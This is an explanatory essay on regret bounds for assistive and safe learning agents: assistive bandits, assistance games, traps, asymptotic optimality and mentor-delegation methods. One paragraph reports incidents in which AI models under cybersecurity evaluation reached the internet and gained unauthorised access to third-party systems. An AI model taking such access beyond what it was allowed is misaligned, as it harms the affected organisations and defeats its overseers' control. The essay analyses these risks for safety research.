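Helping would be easy if the human already knew the rewards. Suppose there are two arms whose average rewards differ by 0.4, and the human suggests the better one 60% of the time, independently in each round. A robot that always pulls the arm the human has suggested most often has a total expected regret of at most about 20, however long it runs. In an ordinary bandit, regret must grow like log T, where T is the number of rounds.

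### When can a robot help a learner?

The same robot can fail if the human is still learning. Suppose a familiar arm always pays 0.5, and an unfamiliar one pays 1 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. The human suggests the unfamiliar arm first, and after that whichever arm has the higher average so far. With probability 0.1, the first pull pays nothing, and the human then suggests the familiar arm. If the robot settles ties in favour of the latest suggestion, it follows this one, and nobody tries the better arm again, so they lose 0.4 per round on average forever.

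Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid this if the human is noisily greedy, meaning the human is most likely to suggest the arm with the highest average reward so far. The robot sets aside a shrinking share of rounds to try every arm, and otherwise pulls the arm the human has suggested most often. For example, it could explore in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, or 1,000 rounds in a million. The human's averages then approach the true ones, and the average regret tends to zero, though the theorem doesn't give a rate.

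They also prove a necessary condition. Suppose each arm is equally likely to be the best, and the robot picks a wrong arm in round t with probability at most f. Then the human's suggestions up to that round must contain at least

$$(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$$

bits of information about which arm is best. With 1,024 arms and f = 1%, this is 8.9 bits. For two arms the expression is never positive, so the condition is empty, but only because the proof rounds one term up to a full bit. Without the rounding, two arms require 0.92 bits. The robot affects whether the condition holds, because the human can't provide information about an arm that nobody has pulled.

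### Why a worse learner can be easier to help

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4, and both give 0 otherwise. The human follows win-stay-lose-shift, suggesting the same arm again after a reward of 1 and the other arm after a reward of 0. Acting alone, they leave A after 20% of pulls and B after 60%, so they spend a quarter of their time on B. Their average loss compared with always pulling A stays at 0.1 per round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds.

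With a robot, each suggestion reveals the last reward. If the robot pulled B, the reward was 1 if the human suggests B next and 0 if the human suggests A. The robot can therefore reconstruct every reward and run any bandit algorithm on them. A good algorithm has regret of order ln T divided by the gap, which is about 23 here.

Another person might suggest the arm with the higher average reward, apart from occasional experiments that become rarer over time. Without the robot, this person's average loss can tend to zero. But after 100 pulls of A with an average of 0.8 and 20 pulls of B with an average of 0.4, one more reward can't change which average is higher, so the next suggestion doesn't reveal that reward. The robot can do equally well by copying this person, but it has less information to help it do better.

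The argument depends on rewards of 0 or 1. With more possible values, a win-stay-lose-shift human would reveal only whether each reward counted as a win. The robot must also know the human's rule and be free to override the suggestions.

Chan and colleagues tested this by training neural networks to help simulated humans in 50-round games with four arms. The table shows how much total reward the robot's help added, depending on what the robot assumed about the human. An ε-greedy human usually picks the arm with the best average reward but occasionally picks at random.

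| Simulated human | Robot assumes the correct strategy | Robot assumes ε-greedy | Robot assumes the human knows the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Posterior sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (a noisy form of optimism) | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (near-optimal alone) | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

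Win-stay-lose-shift gained the most, with a regret of 3.5 with help, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. Across 12 strategies, those whose first five suggestions contained more information about the best arm had lower regret with help (a correlation of −0.82). The loss for the Gittins index reflects imperfect training, since a robot could have copied the suggestions.

The researchers tested no real people, and the table shows how much depends on modelling the human correctly. People also have biases that these strategies leave out. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), Koller, Patten and Vincze simulated a risk-averse human and found only a small, statistically inconclusive gain from help when the riskier arm was better. A robot that plans with a model of human learning may also change what people want, according to *Towards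 Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023).

### What an observer can learn by watching

An observer who can't choose the arms learns much less from a good learner. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) prove in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that if a learner pulls a poor arm n times on average, any estimate of that arm's reward from the learner's choices has a worst-case expected error of at least 1/(16√n). A learner with logarithmic regret pulls a poor arm only about log T times in T rounds, so this bound falls like 1/√(log T). Increasing T from 1,000 to a trillion would only halve it.

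The learner's choices must also depend on the rewards. Someone who tries arms at random for a fixed period and then commits to one reveals which arm looked best, but not by how much. For optimistic learners whose algorithm is known, Guo and colleagues construct estimators that match their lower bound.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, instead estimate the learner's beliefs about the arms from the probability that it picks each one. If bad luck has convinced the learner that a good arm is poor, the observer recovers that mistaken belief. The method is reliable only while the learner divides its choices among several arms. Once a probability is close to 0 or 1, a small error in estimating it causes a large error in the estimated belief.

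### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the human knows. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a version where the assistant announces its policy at the start of each episode. The human responds with the best policy given that announcement, and the assistant then sees the human's complete policy. Both know the transition probabilities. In the paper's maze example, the assistant unlocks doors while the human steers a cart towards prizes whose location the assistant doesn't know. By choosing which doors to unlock, the assistant can change the maze in which it observes the human.

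Each human response rules out the reward functions under which it would have been a mistake. The algorithm picks a reward function that fits all the responses so far, finds the best joint policy for it, and announces the assistant's part of that policy. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that average regret tends to zero with probability one if the human always responds optimally and breaks ties at random.

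The theorem also requires that the human's responses can expose the assistant's errors. If a wrong reward function leads the assistant to a suboptimal policy, at least one of the human's best responses must be a mistake under that wrong reward function. Suppose the assistant can open only one of two doors, with a small prize behind the left door and a large one behind the right. If it opens the left door, wrongly believing the large prize is there, the human takes the small prize. The human would do the same if the assistant were right, so the assistant never discovers its error and keeps opening the wrong door in a fixed share of episodes.

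The proof divides the possible reward functions into finitely many groups. Each time the assistant chooses badly, the response has some chance of eliminating an entire group, so the bad choices eventually stop. The argument gives no useful rate, because a bound derived from it would grow with the number of policies the human could choose, which in the maze is 4³⁹², or about 10²³⁶.

If the assistant could set the transition probabilities to any values, a single response could identify the reward up to scale and an added constant. But the assistant would already need to know the reward to design such an environment. The construction also relies on the human breaking ties between equally good actions in a particular way in all but one state.

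In simulations, the algorithm's regret per episode fell within a few episodes to well below that of a standard method, which used the human's responses to only one policy. A Bayesian version also improved with experience when the human made mistakes, but Kleine Büning and colleagues do not prove a regret guarantee for that case.

### Assistance regret

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. In each of T rounds, the human has a preference θ_t, which may change between rounds, and takes an action that depends on it. The assistant sees only this action and responds with its own. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the preference and the two actions.

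For example, suppose a human wants coffee, tea or water, each in a third of the rounds, and can press one of two buttons to tell the assistant. The reward is 1 for the right drink and 0 otherwise. At first the buttons have no meaning, so the human and the assistant have to develop a code. The best code satisfies two thirds of the requests, because two buttons can indicate only two drinks.

A human policy π_H assigns an action to every preference, and an assistant policy π_A assigns a response to every human action. Write r_t(π_H, π_A) for the reward they produce under θ_t, and OPT for the highest total reward that any single pair of policies could have earned over all T rounds. For a chosen fraction α, the assistance regret is

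$$R^\alpha(T) = \alpha\,\mathrm{OPT} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi_H^t, \pi_A^t),$$

where π_H^t and π_A^t are the policies in use in round t. The theorems set α to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. In the example, a pair with no regret by this measure may satisfy only 42% of requests, compared with 67% for the best code and 33% for an assistant that always serves coffee. Sublinear assistance regret therefore allows a permanent loss of up to 37% of the best joint reward.

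### Where the 63% comes from

We can think of the assistant's policy as a menu with one item for each button. The human presses whichever button gives the best item, so the problem is to choose the menu. Adding an item helps less when the menu already covers more requests. This property, called submodularity, makes efficient approximation possible.

The algorithm first solves an easier problem in which the menu may contain fractions of items. Suppose ten items would each satisfy a request, and each is on this menu with weight 0.1. In the easier problem, the request counts as fully satisfied. If a real menu includes each item independently with probability 0.1, the chance that it contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the same total weight is spread over more items, this chance falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

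Ananthakrishnan and colleagues conclude that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction in every game unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. Choosing a menu includes, as a special case, picking k sets that together cover as many elements as possible. Uriel Feige proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where k sets cover everything from cases where no k sets cover much more than 63% of the elements. An efficient learning algorithm with sublinear regret for a larger α could tell these cases apart.

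This limit concerns computing time and matters only in large games. Two buttons and three drinks give nine menus, which are easy to compare, but 20 buttons and 20 responses give about 10²⁶, too many to check one by one.

### How the regret splits

In the first algorithm, the human runs a central procedure that uses past preferences to choose policies for both players. The human follows their own half, but the assistant doesn't see the other half and has to find good responses by trial and error. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that

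$$R^\alpha(T) \le R_{\text{central}} + R_{\text{track}}(S) + \delta T.$$

R_central is the regret the procedure would have if it controlled both players. The procedure switches policies more than S times with probability at most δ. R_track(S) is the assistant's regret against a benchmark that can change up to S times, similar to the dynamic regret of an agent that follows changing preferences.

The central procedure therefore has to be good without switching often. With M_H human actions and M_A assistant actions, its regret is of order M_A M_H √T, and it switches about √(M_A M_H T) times, up to logarithms. Tracking S changes adds about M_H √(M_A S T), which makes the total

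$$M_H^{5/4} M_A^{3/4}\, T^{3/4} + M_A M_H \sqrt{T},$$

again up to logarithms. The assistant can use any algorithm with the best possible tracking regret.

The second algorithm improves the rate to √T by having the human announce each switch. Before play starts, the human and the assistant agree on a code that maps sequences of human actions to assistant policies, and on a random string that marks the start of a message. With two buttons and a million rounds, the string is 40 presses long, so the chance that it ever appears by accident is below one in a million. Another four presses specify one of the nine menus. The assistant no longer has to rediscover its policy after each switch, but each announcement takes 44 rounds that the human could have used to request drinks.

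Both bounds are informative only over long horizons. In the drinks example, if we include the logarithms and set the constants to one, the first bound falls below the largest possible regret after about ten billion rounds, and the second after about ten million.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe √T as optimal up to logarithmic factors, but their lower bound doesn't show that √T is necessary for the guarantee they prove. The bound is for α = 1, and in its example an assistant that guesses at random already earns more than 63% of the best possible reward.

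### What the theorems require

The human must follow a prescribed algorithm, which involves solving an optimisation problem with M_A M_H variables and sampling from complicated distributions. The human must also know what reward every pair of actions would have produced. The people Chan and colleagues had in mind are very different, because they discover their preferences by trying things.

The assistant also sees the reward after each round, unlike the robot in the assistive bandit, which never sees it. If the reward is the human's satisfaction, the human would have to rate every outcome, and biased ratings would undermine the guarantee. Actions also don't affect later rounds, so the theorems don't cover tasks in which a mistake has lasting consequences.

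Finally, the preferences for every round must be fixed before play. They may differ between rounds but can't depend on what the human and assistant do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if preferences can react to the interaction, regret against the full benchmark (α = 1) can be linear.

The drinks example shows why. Suppose an adversary sees everything up to the current round and knows how likely each policy is, but not which policies the players will draw. If coffee and tea would each succeed more than half the time, each must have a button that the assistant answers correctly more than half the time. These must be different buttons, which leaves none for water, so water succeeds at most half the time. The adversary can therefore always pick a drink with a success rate of at most 50%. One of the three drinks comes up in at most a third of the rounds, and a code that leaves it out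 would have satisfied at least two thirds of the requests, so the regret is at least T/6.

This example gives no positive regret against the 63% benchmark, because 42% is less than half. The same argument does give linear regret when there are at least five preferences and one fewer human action than preferences. With ten preferences and nine actions, the pair loses at least 0.069 per round against the same benchmark.

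The proof relies on the two players having no shared secret. If they could secretly agree in each round on a randomly chosen drink to leave out, they would satisfy any request with probability two thirds. The theorem also describes a worst case. People's preferences can react to an assistant, as when recommendations shape tastes, without reacting in the most damaging way. A guarantee for such people would need an assumption about how their preferences react.

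## Why can an agent with low regret still do great harm while it learns?

Suppose the people involved cause none of these problems, so their preferences are stable and every answer is honest. Suppose also that an agent choosing treatments for T patients has regret of at most 2√T, where a death counts as 0 and a full recovery as 1. Over 10,000 patients, this bound allows 200 deaths that the best treatment would have prevented. Over a million patients, it allows 2,000. The number of such deaths can keep growing even as their share of all patients tends to zero.

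### What the sum leaves out

Most of the theorems assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, which caps the loss from any disaster at 1. Suppose a death is 1,000 times as bad as a needless headache. If a death is a loss of 1, a headache is a loss of only 0.001. An agent that gave each of T patients a headache would lose 0.001T, which stays within the regret bound of 2√T until T passes four million. With four million patients, the same bound would also allow 4,000 deaths.

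If the loss in a single round has no upper limit, an agent can have a low average loss and still suffer individual losses of any size. *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (2021) gives counterexamples in which regret is sublinear but single-round losses are unbounded. A simple case is an agent that loses 1 in round 2, 2 in round 4, 3 in round 8 and so on. After about a million rounds, its average loss is 0.0002, but its latest loss is 20.

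The shortfall in each round is an average over everything that could happen under the chosen policy. A shortfall of 0.01 may mean slight discomfort for every patient or an extra 1% chance of death. Stronger guarantees for individual rounds therefore give only limited protection. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that even the Uniform-PAC criterion of Dann and colleagues permits a very bad policy in some late round. That paper's own criterion bounds the shortfall in every round by an amount that shrinks over time, and *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes it as the stronger of the two. But a bound such as 1/√t in round t would still allow the worst possible treatment for the first patient and an extra 10% chance of death for the hundredth.

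The difference between averages and totals matters more when harm is irreparable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) contrasts the average chance of catastrophe per round with the total chance over all rounds. Sublinear regret limits only the average. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in round t is 0.01/√t. Over 10,000 rounds, the average chance is 0.0002, and the agent has about a 14% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Over a million rounds, the average falls to 0.00002, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout also falls, to about two in a billion.

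Regret also includes only harms that lower the reward. If a taxi passenger's score depends only on journey time and the worst jolt, an agent could force a cyclist off the road on every ride and still have zero regret. More comparisons from passengers wouldn't change this.

### Unlucky runs

A regret bound that holds with 95% probability places no limit on regret in the other 5% of runs. Expected regret averages over all runs, but very bad runs can be too rare to affect the average much.

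Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study bandit algorithms whose expected regret grows as slowly as possible, which means in proportion to log T. They prove that for many common kinds of reward distribution, these algorithms satisfy

$$P(R(T) > x) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

for values of x from any small power of T up to a constant share of T. The symbol ≈ means that the two sides have about the same order of magnitude when T is large.

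Suppose two treatments have normally distributed rewards with variance 1 and averages that differ by 0.5. Over 10,000 patients, regret is typically about 37, with a standard deviation of about 17. If regret followed a normal distribution, a value above 1,000 would be 56 standard deviations away and would never occur in practice. Under the 1/x rule, the chance of such a value is roughly one in 1,000.

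According to Fan and Glynn, such a run most likely happens because the best arm does badly in its first few trials. The algorithm then rarely tries that arm again, so it has little chance to correct the mistake. More exploration makes these runs rarer. Doubling it cuts the chance of regret above x to about 1/x², or one in a million here, but gives more patients the treatment that looks worse.

The logarithmic rate also depends on the right noise model. Fan and Glynn show that if the best arm's rewards vary more than the standard optimistic algorithm assumes, expected regret can grow like a power of T. The larger the mismatch, the closer the growth is to linear.

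### When a reset hides the damage

Episodic theorems assume that the environment resets after each episode. A taxi that crashes in the first step of a ten-step episode therefore loses at most 10 units of reward, and the next episode begins with an undamaged car and an unhurt passenger. *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (2023) gives a method that keeps both the regret and the number of resets sublinear. That could still mean 1,000 resets in a million episodes, and someone has to be able to carry out each one.

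Other theorems have no reset but assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. For such processes, *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) cites a lower bound on regret of order √(DSAT), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of time steps. D is the diameter, roughly the time the agent needs to get between the two states that are hardest to connect. D grows as mistakes become harder to recover from, and a trap makes it infinite.

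*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious way that some definitions of regret avoid the problem: they compare the agent with the best it could do from the states it has reached. Once the taxi is a wreck, no policy can earn anything, so the agent has no further regret. Arora and colleagues identified the same flaw in ordinary regret.

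Software tests can also have effects that restarting the test environment doesn't undo, such as intrusions into other people's computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models under evaluation reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that several of its models under evaluation had also accessed third-party systems.

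### Why no agent can guarantee to avoid a trap

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow linearly once the agent enters it. If traps are possible, an agent without help or prior knowledge can't guarantee sublinear regret, even when there are only two possible environments.

In the first environment, action a earns 1 and leaves the agent where it is, while action b leads to a state that pays 0 forever. In the second, the two actions swap roles. Before its first action, the agent has no information about which environment it is in, so it takes a with the same probability p in both. It enters the trap immediately with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. The best policy earns T, so the expected regrets satisfy

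$$R_1(T) + R_2(T) \ge (1-p)T + pT = T.$$

At least one of them is therefore T/2 or more, whatever actions the agent takes. Over a million steps, that is 500,000. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits an example of this kind to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter.

The argument holds even if the agent knows exactly how bad the trap is, as long as it doesn't know which action leads there. Comparisons don't help either if people compare only trajectories that the agent has already run, because the agent is already in the trap by the time someone reports that it is worse.

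A safe alternative lets the agent avoid the harm but not the regret. Suppose the agent can also wait, which earns 0.5 and provides no information. An agent that always waits has a regret of T/2 in both environments. An agent that tosses a coin between a and b, and repeats the chosen action if it isn't the trap, has the same expected regret in both, even though it ends up in the trap half the time.

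Prior knowledge can reduce the risk. If the agent has good reason to be 99% sure that a is safe, taking a has an expected regret of 0.01T, which is still linear in T. The expected regret becomes zero only if the agent can rule out the second environment completely.

### Acting optimally from here on

Traps make it impossible to guarantee sublinear regret, so theorists have also studied a weaker goal called asymptotic optimality. It only requires the agent to end up acting as well as possible from the situation it is in by then. Let h be the agent's history before step t, V^π(h) the expected future reward of its policy π after h, and V⋆(h) the highest expected future reward possible after h. Both values are discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, where 1 means maximal reward forever.

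An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

$$V^\star(h_{<t}) - V^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

An environment is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of these gaps over the steps so far tends to zero, again with probability 1 in every computable environment.

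An agent in a trap easily meets both requirements, because if every action earns 0, every action is optimal. Leike and colleagues show what else sublinear regret requires, mainly recoverability. This means that if an agent follows the worst policy for t steps and then switches to the best one, the future value it loses tends to zero as t grows.

With ordinary discounting, recoverability excludes some environments without traps as well as those with them. Suppose it takes five steps without reward to get back from a mistake. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent loses 41% of its future value each time it makes this detour, so the loss doesn't tend to zero. If the agent instead looks further ahead as it gets older, the same five steps matter less and less.

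### Why an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that even this modest goal is not, in general, compatible with caution. They assume that in the true environment no sequence of actions leads to a value approaching 1, which they call the No Heaven Assumption. The agent may still receive the maximal reward infinitely often, but not nearly all the time.

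The central step is to show that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent tries everything infinitely often. Suppose that, in a situation that keeps recurring, the agent takes some action n times, such as mixing two chemicals in a laboratory, and then never takes it again.

A second environment could behave exactly like the true one until the agent mixes the chemicals for the (n + 1)th time, and then give maximal reward forever. This environment is also computable, so the guarantee covers it. Because the agent never mixes the chemicals an (n + 1)th time, it observes the same things in both environments and behaves the same way.

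In the second environment, mixing the chemicals once more would have a value of 1 each time the situation recurs. But under the No Heaven Assumption, the agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin, so the gap doesn't tend to zero, which contradicts the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to plans of any fixed length, as long as a program can carry out the plan and recognise when to start it.

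From this they prove that any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event with probability at least ε, for some ε above zero. Otherwise it becomes inaccessible. If the event stays accessible, the agent carries out the plan infinitely often, and the chance that the event has not happened after n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, this chance is below 1% after 500 attempts.

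The conclusion is slightly weaker for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent. The event either happens or is no longer regularly accessible, meaning the agent no longer spends a steady share of its time in any situation that offers a fixed chance of the event.

The paper's title refers to the case where the event is the agent's own destruction, but the theorem applies equally to the death of a patient or the loss of a hospital's records. It doesn't predict whether the event will occur or become inaccessible, or when. Inaccessibility may also be harmless, as with a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself. But Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity before it could no longer cause its own destruction.

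Researchers already knew that agents designed for sublinear regret in trap-free environments fall into traps when placed in environments that have them. The new result is stronger because it assumes only asymptotic optimality, which is a much weaker requirement than sublinear regret.

Agents with the strong guarantee do exist, at least in theory. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, constructed the first one, called Inq. It starts with a probability distribution over all computable environments and usually takes the action that looks best. At random times, it instead takes a step of an "expedition", the plan of a given length that it expects to teach it the most about its environment. The probability of taking a step of an m-step expedition is

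$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta \times \text{expected information gain}\right\},$$

where η is a constant. Inq has only a finite amount to learn in expectation, so its exploration eventually fades. But the formula includes no term for danger. A plan that would probably kill the agent can still have a high information gain.

Inq also has to decide separately to take each step of an expedition. For a ten-step expedition, the first term is 1/1,100, so the chance of completing it this way is below 10⁻³⁰, unless Inq's other plans involve the same actions. The guarantee therefore doesn't imply that Inq would learn in any realistic amount of time.

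### Which agents escape the argument?

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns infinitely many steps. If someone will switch the agent off after 10,000 steps, asymptotic optimality doesn't restrict anything it does before then, so the agent can be as cautious as its designer likes. The argument with two environments also applies to finite runs, because it gives a regret of at least T/2 for every T.

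Discounting, by contrast, doesn't avoid the theorem. The proof works with any discount weights that have a finite sum, and Inq's guarantee covers the usual kind. A short-sighted agent may even be more dangerous. With a discount factor of 0.9, a disaster that ends all reward 50 steps from now lowers a plan's value by at most about 0.5%.

Another solution is to require less than full optimality, but this protects only agents that are already doing nearly as well as they think possible. Suppose the agent only has to come within 0.1 of the best possible value in every environment. The imagined paradise has a value of 1, so an agent whose value stays above 0.9 doesn't need to look for it, but one whose value stays at 0.5 still has to try everything.

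A Bayesian agent that maximises its expected reward can also stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always pays 0.5. A second pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, though the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it will never pay. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it then thinks there is about a 99% chance that the action will never pay. Another try is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent sticks with the first action.

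This agent gives up the guarantee, since it still has a 1% chance of missing a better action forever. Whether it also avoids disasters depends on the beliefs it starts with. Leike and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a sufficiently bad prior can make a Bayesian agent follow almost any bad policy, as long as the policy earns some reward.

Prior knowledge makes some experiments unnecessary. The proof relies on the agent treating every computable environment as possible, including one where driving off a cliff for the hundredth time leads to paradise. If the designer can exclude all such environments, the agent no longer has to test the cliff, but it still has to try any fatal action that the designer forgot to exclude. Kosoy notes that people already have the knowledge needed for tasks they can do, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write down, so it may be easier to let the agent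 ask someone.

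## Which results bound harm during learning, and what do they require?

An agent that can ask someone before it acts can learn where a trap is without falling into it. Kosoy uses this to prove a regret bound for environments that have traps and no resets. In each round, the agent either acts or delegates to an advisor, who acts in its place. When it delegates, the agent sees the advisor's action and what happens next.

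### Delegating when an action might be fatal

In every state, the advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and it must have a probability above some ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. It can otherwise be a poor guide. In a bandit, where no arm destroys long-run value, someone who picks among ten arms at random qualifies for any ε below 0.1. An agent that always delegated to this person would have linear regret, so the agent has to become better than its advisor.

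The agent already knows the reward of every state but has to learn how to reach the good ones. It starts with N hypotheses, each specifying how the environment responds to actions and how the advisor behaves. At regular intervals, it picks a hypothesis by posterior sampling and plans to follow the best policy under it. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the action is safe as long as the true hypothesis remains, because the advisor never does anything fatal. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor.

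Delegating in this case is always informative. The advisor has a chance above ε of taking the planned action under the hypothesis the agent is following, but no chance under at least one other hypothesis. If the advisor takes the action, the agent can rule out that other hypothesis. If not, the hypothesis the agent was following becomes less likely. When there are only two actions and one leads to a trap, a single delegation is enough to identify the safe action, because the advisor always takes it.

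The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, because otherwise a far-fetched hypothesis could make it delegate forever. If the agent discards the true hypothesis, it may enter a trap, and one term in the regret bound covers this risk.

Kosoy uses a discount factor γ, which gives a horizon of about T = 1/(1 − γ) steps. Total regret is of order T^(3/4), and with high probability the number of delegations is of order T^(1/4). For a million steps, these rates give about 31,600 units of lost reward and 32 delegations, but both bounds also contain a factor of N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, and factors that depend on ε and the number of actions. With ten hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 0.1 and constants set to one, the regret bound exceeds the largest possible loss until the horizon reaches about 46 million steps.

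### Multiplying the chances of survival

In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues replace the sum of rewards with a product. The payoff μ_t is the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe in round t, given that it has avoided it so far. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout. If x_t is the situation in round t, y_t the agent's action and π^m the mentor's policy, the regret is

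$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t\big(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 in each round. Over 10,000 rounds, its shortfalls add up to 10, a tenth of √T, which is excellent by the usual standard. But the probability that it avoids catastrophe in every round is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005. To have a 99% chance of lasting 10,000 rounds, it would need to keep the risk per round to about one in a million.

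The goal is for this regret to tend to zero as T grows, while the agent asks the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds. Low regret implies that the agent is safe only if the mentor is safe. If the mentor had a 0.999 chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round, an agent certain to cause a catastrophe within 10,000 rounds would have a regret of only about 0.00005.

The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from what the mentor does when asked. Applying those actions to other situations requires an assumption called local generalization. When the agent copies the mentor's action from one situation into another, its chance of avoiding catastrophe must differ from the mentor's own chance there by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. For example, spots of 3.0 and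 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry similar risks. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, the description of the situation would have to place the two spots far apart for the assumption to hold.

### Why a mentor is not enough

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would. In their construction, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. The range is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer about one.

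Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L = 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. It has no information about at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Local generalization limits the chance of catastrophe from a wrong guess to 1 in 20,000 at the middle of a section and 1 in 40,000 on average. The chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is therefore about e^(−450,000/40,000), or 0.00001.

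With a million sections, each wrong guess would be a hundredth as dangerous, and the agent would probably survive. The proof therefore uses far more sections than questions, but far fewer sections than rounds.

The construction needs a mentor whose policy can be arbitrarily complicated, whereas the positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension. For two actions, it is the largest number of situations in which the class allows every possible combination of choices. For example, the class of all rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some threshold" has a VC dimension of 1. With this measure, the situations must be somewhat random, so that an adversary can't keep picking the hardest one. If an adversary can pick them exactly, the theorem requires a stricter measure, the Littlestone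 dimension.

### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

The algorithm assigns a weight to each candidate policy, as Hedge does to each worker. In a small random share of rounds, it queries the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy whose action differs from the mentor's. In the other rounds, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and finds the most similar situation in which it has observed the mentor take the action that policy proposes. If that situation is too different from the current one, it queries the mentor before acting.

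The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the danger of each one. For example, with a single feature between 0 and 1, a million rounds and L = 1, and with constants and logarithms left out, the agent asks at random in 10% of rounds and also whenever the nearest relevant answer is more than 0.0001 away. It makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the total added risk is at most about 0.01.

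With n features, the added risk is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. The total risk never decreases during a run, but it is lower for larger T because the designer sets a smaller distance threshold, which makes the agent ask about smaller differences.

### High reward without resets

An agent can avoid catastrophe without achieving anything. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the method to the goal of high reward, in decision processes with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so an agent that enters a trap loses all the reward the mentor would have gone on to earn.

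The algorithm again combines occasional random questions with a distance check. The assumption of local generalization now applies to the next state. If the agent uses the mentor's action from a similar state, the probabilities of what happens next differ only slightly from those under the mentor's own action. Because mistakes are rare and each has a small effect, the total deviation stays below some small amount D. At every step, the agent's probability of being in any given group of states then differs from the mentor's by at most D. The agent therefore loses at most about D per step, or DT in total. Since D is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), regret is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The number of questions is of the same order.

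The table shows both results for a million rounds, without constants and logarithms.

| Features | Added risk of catastrophe (2024) | Questions (2024) | Reward lost, and also questions (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 31,600 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 251,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 534,000 |

With ten features, the agent asks questions in more than half the rounds, and the bounds still guarantee very little. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their rate is barely sublinear when there are many features, because the agent has to ask questions across the whole space of situations. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded demonstrations could help considerably.

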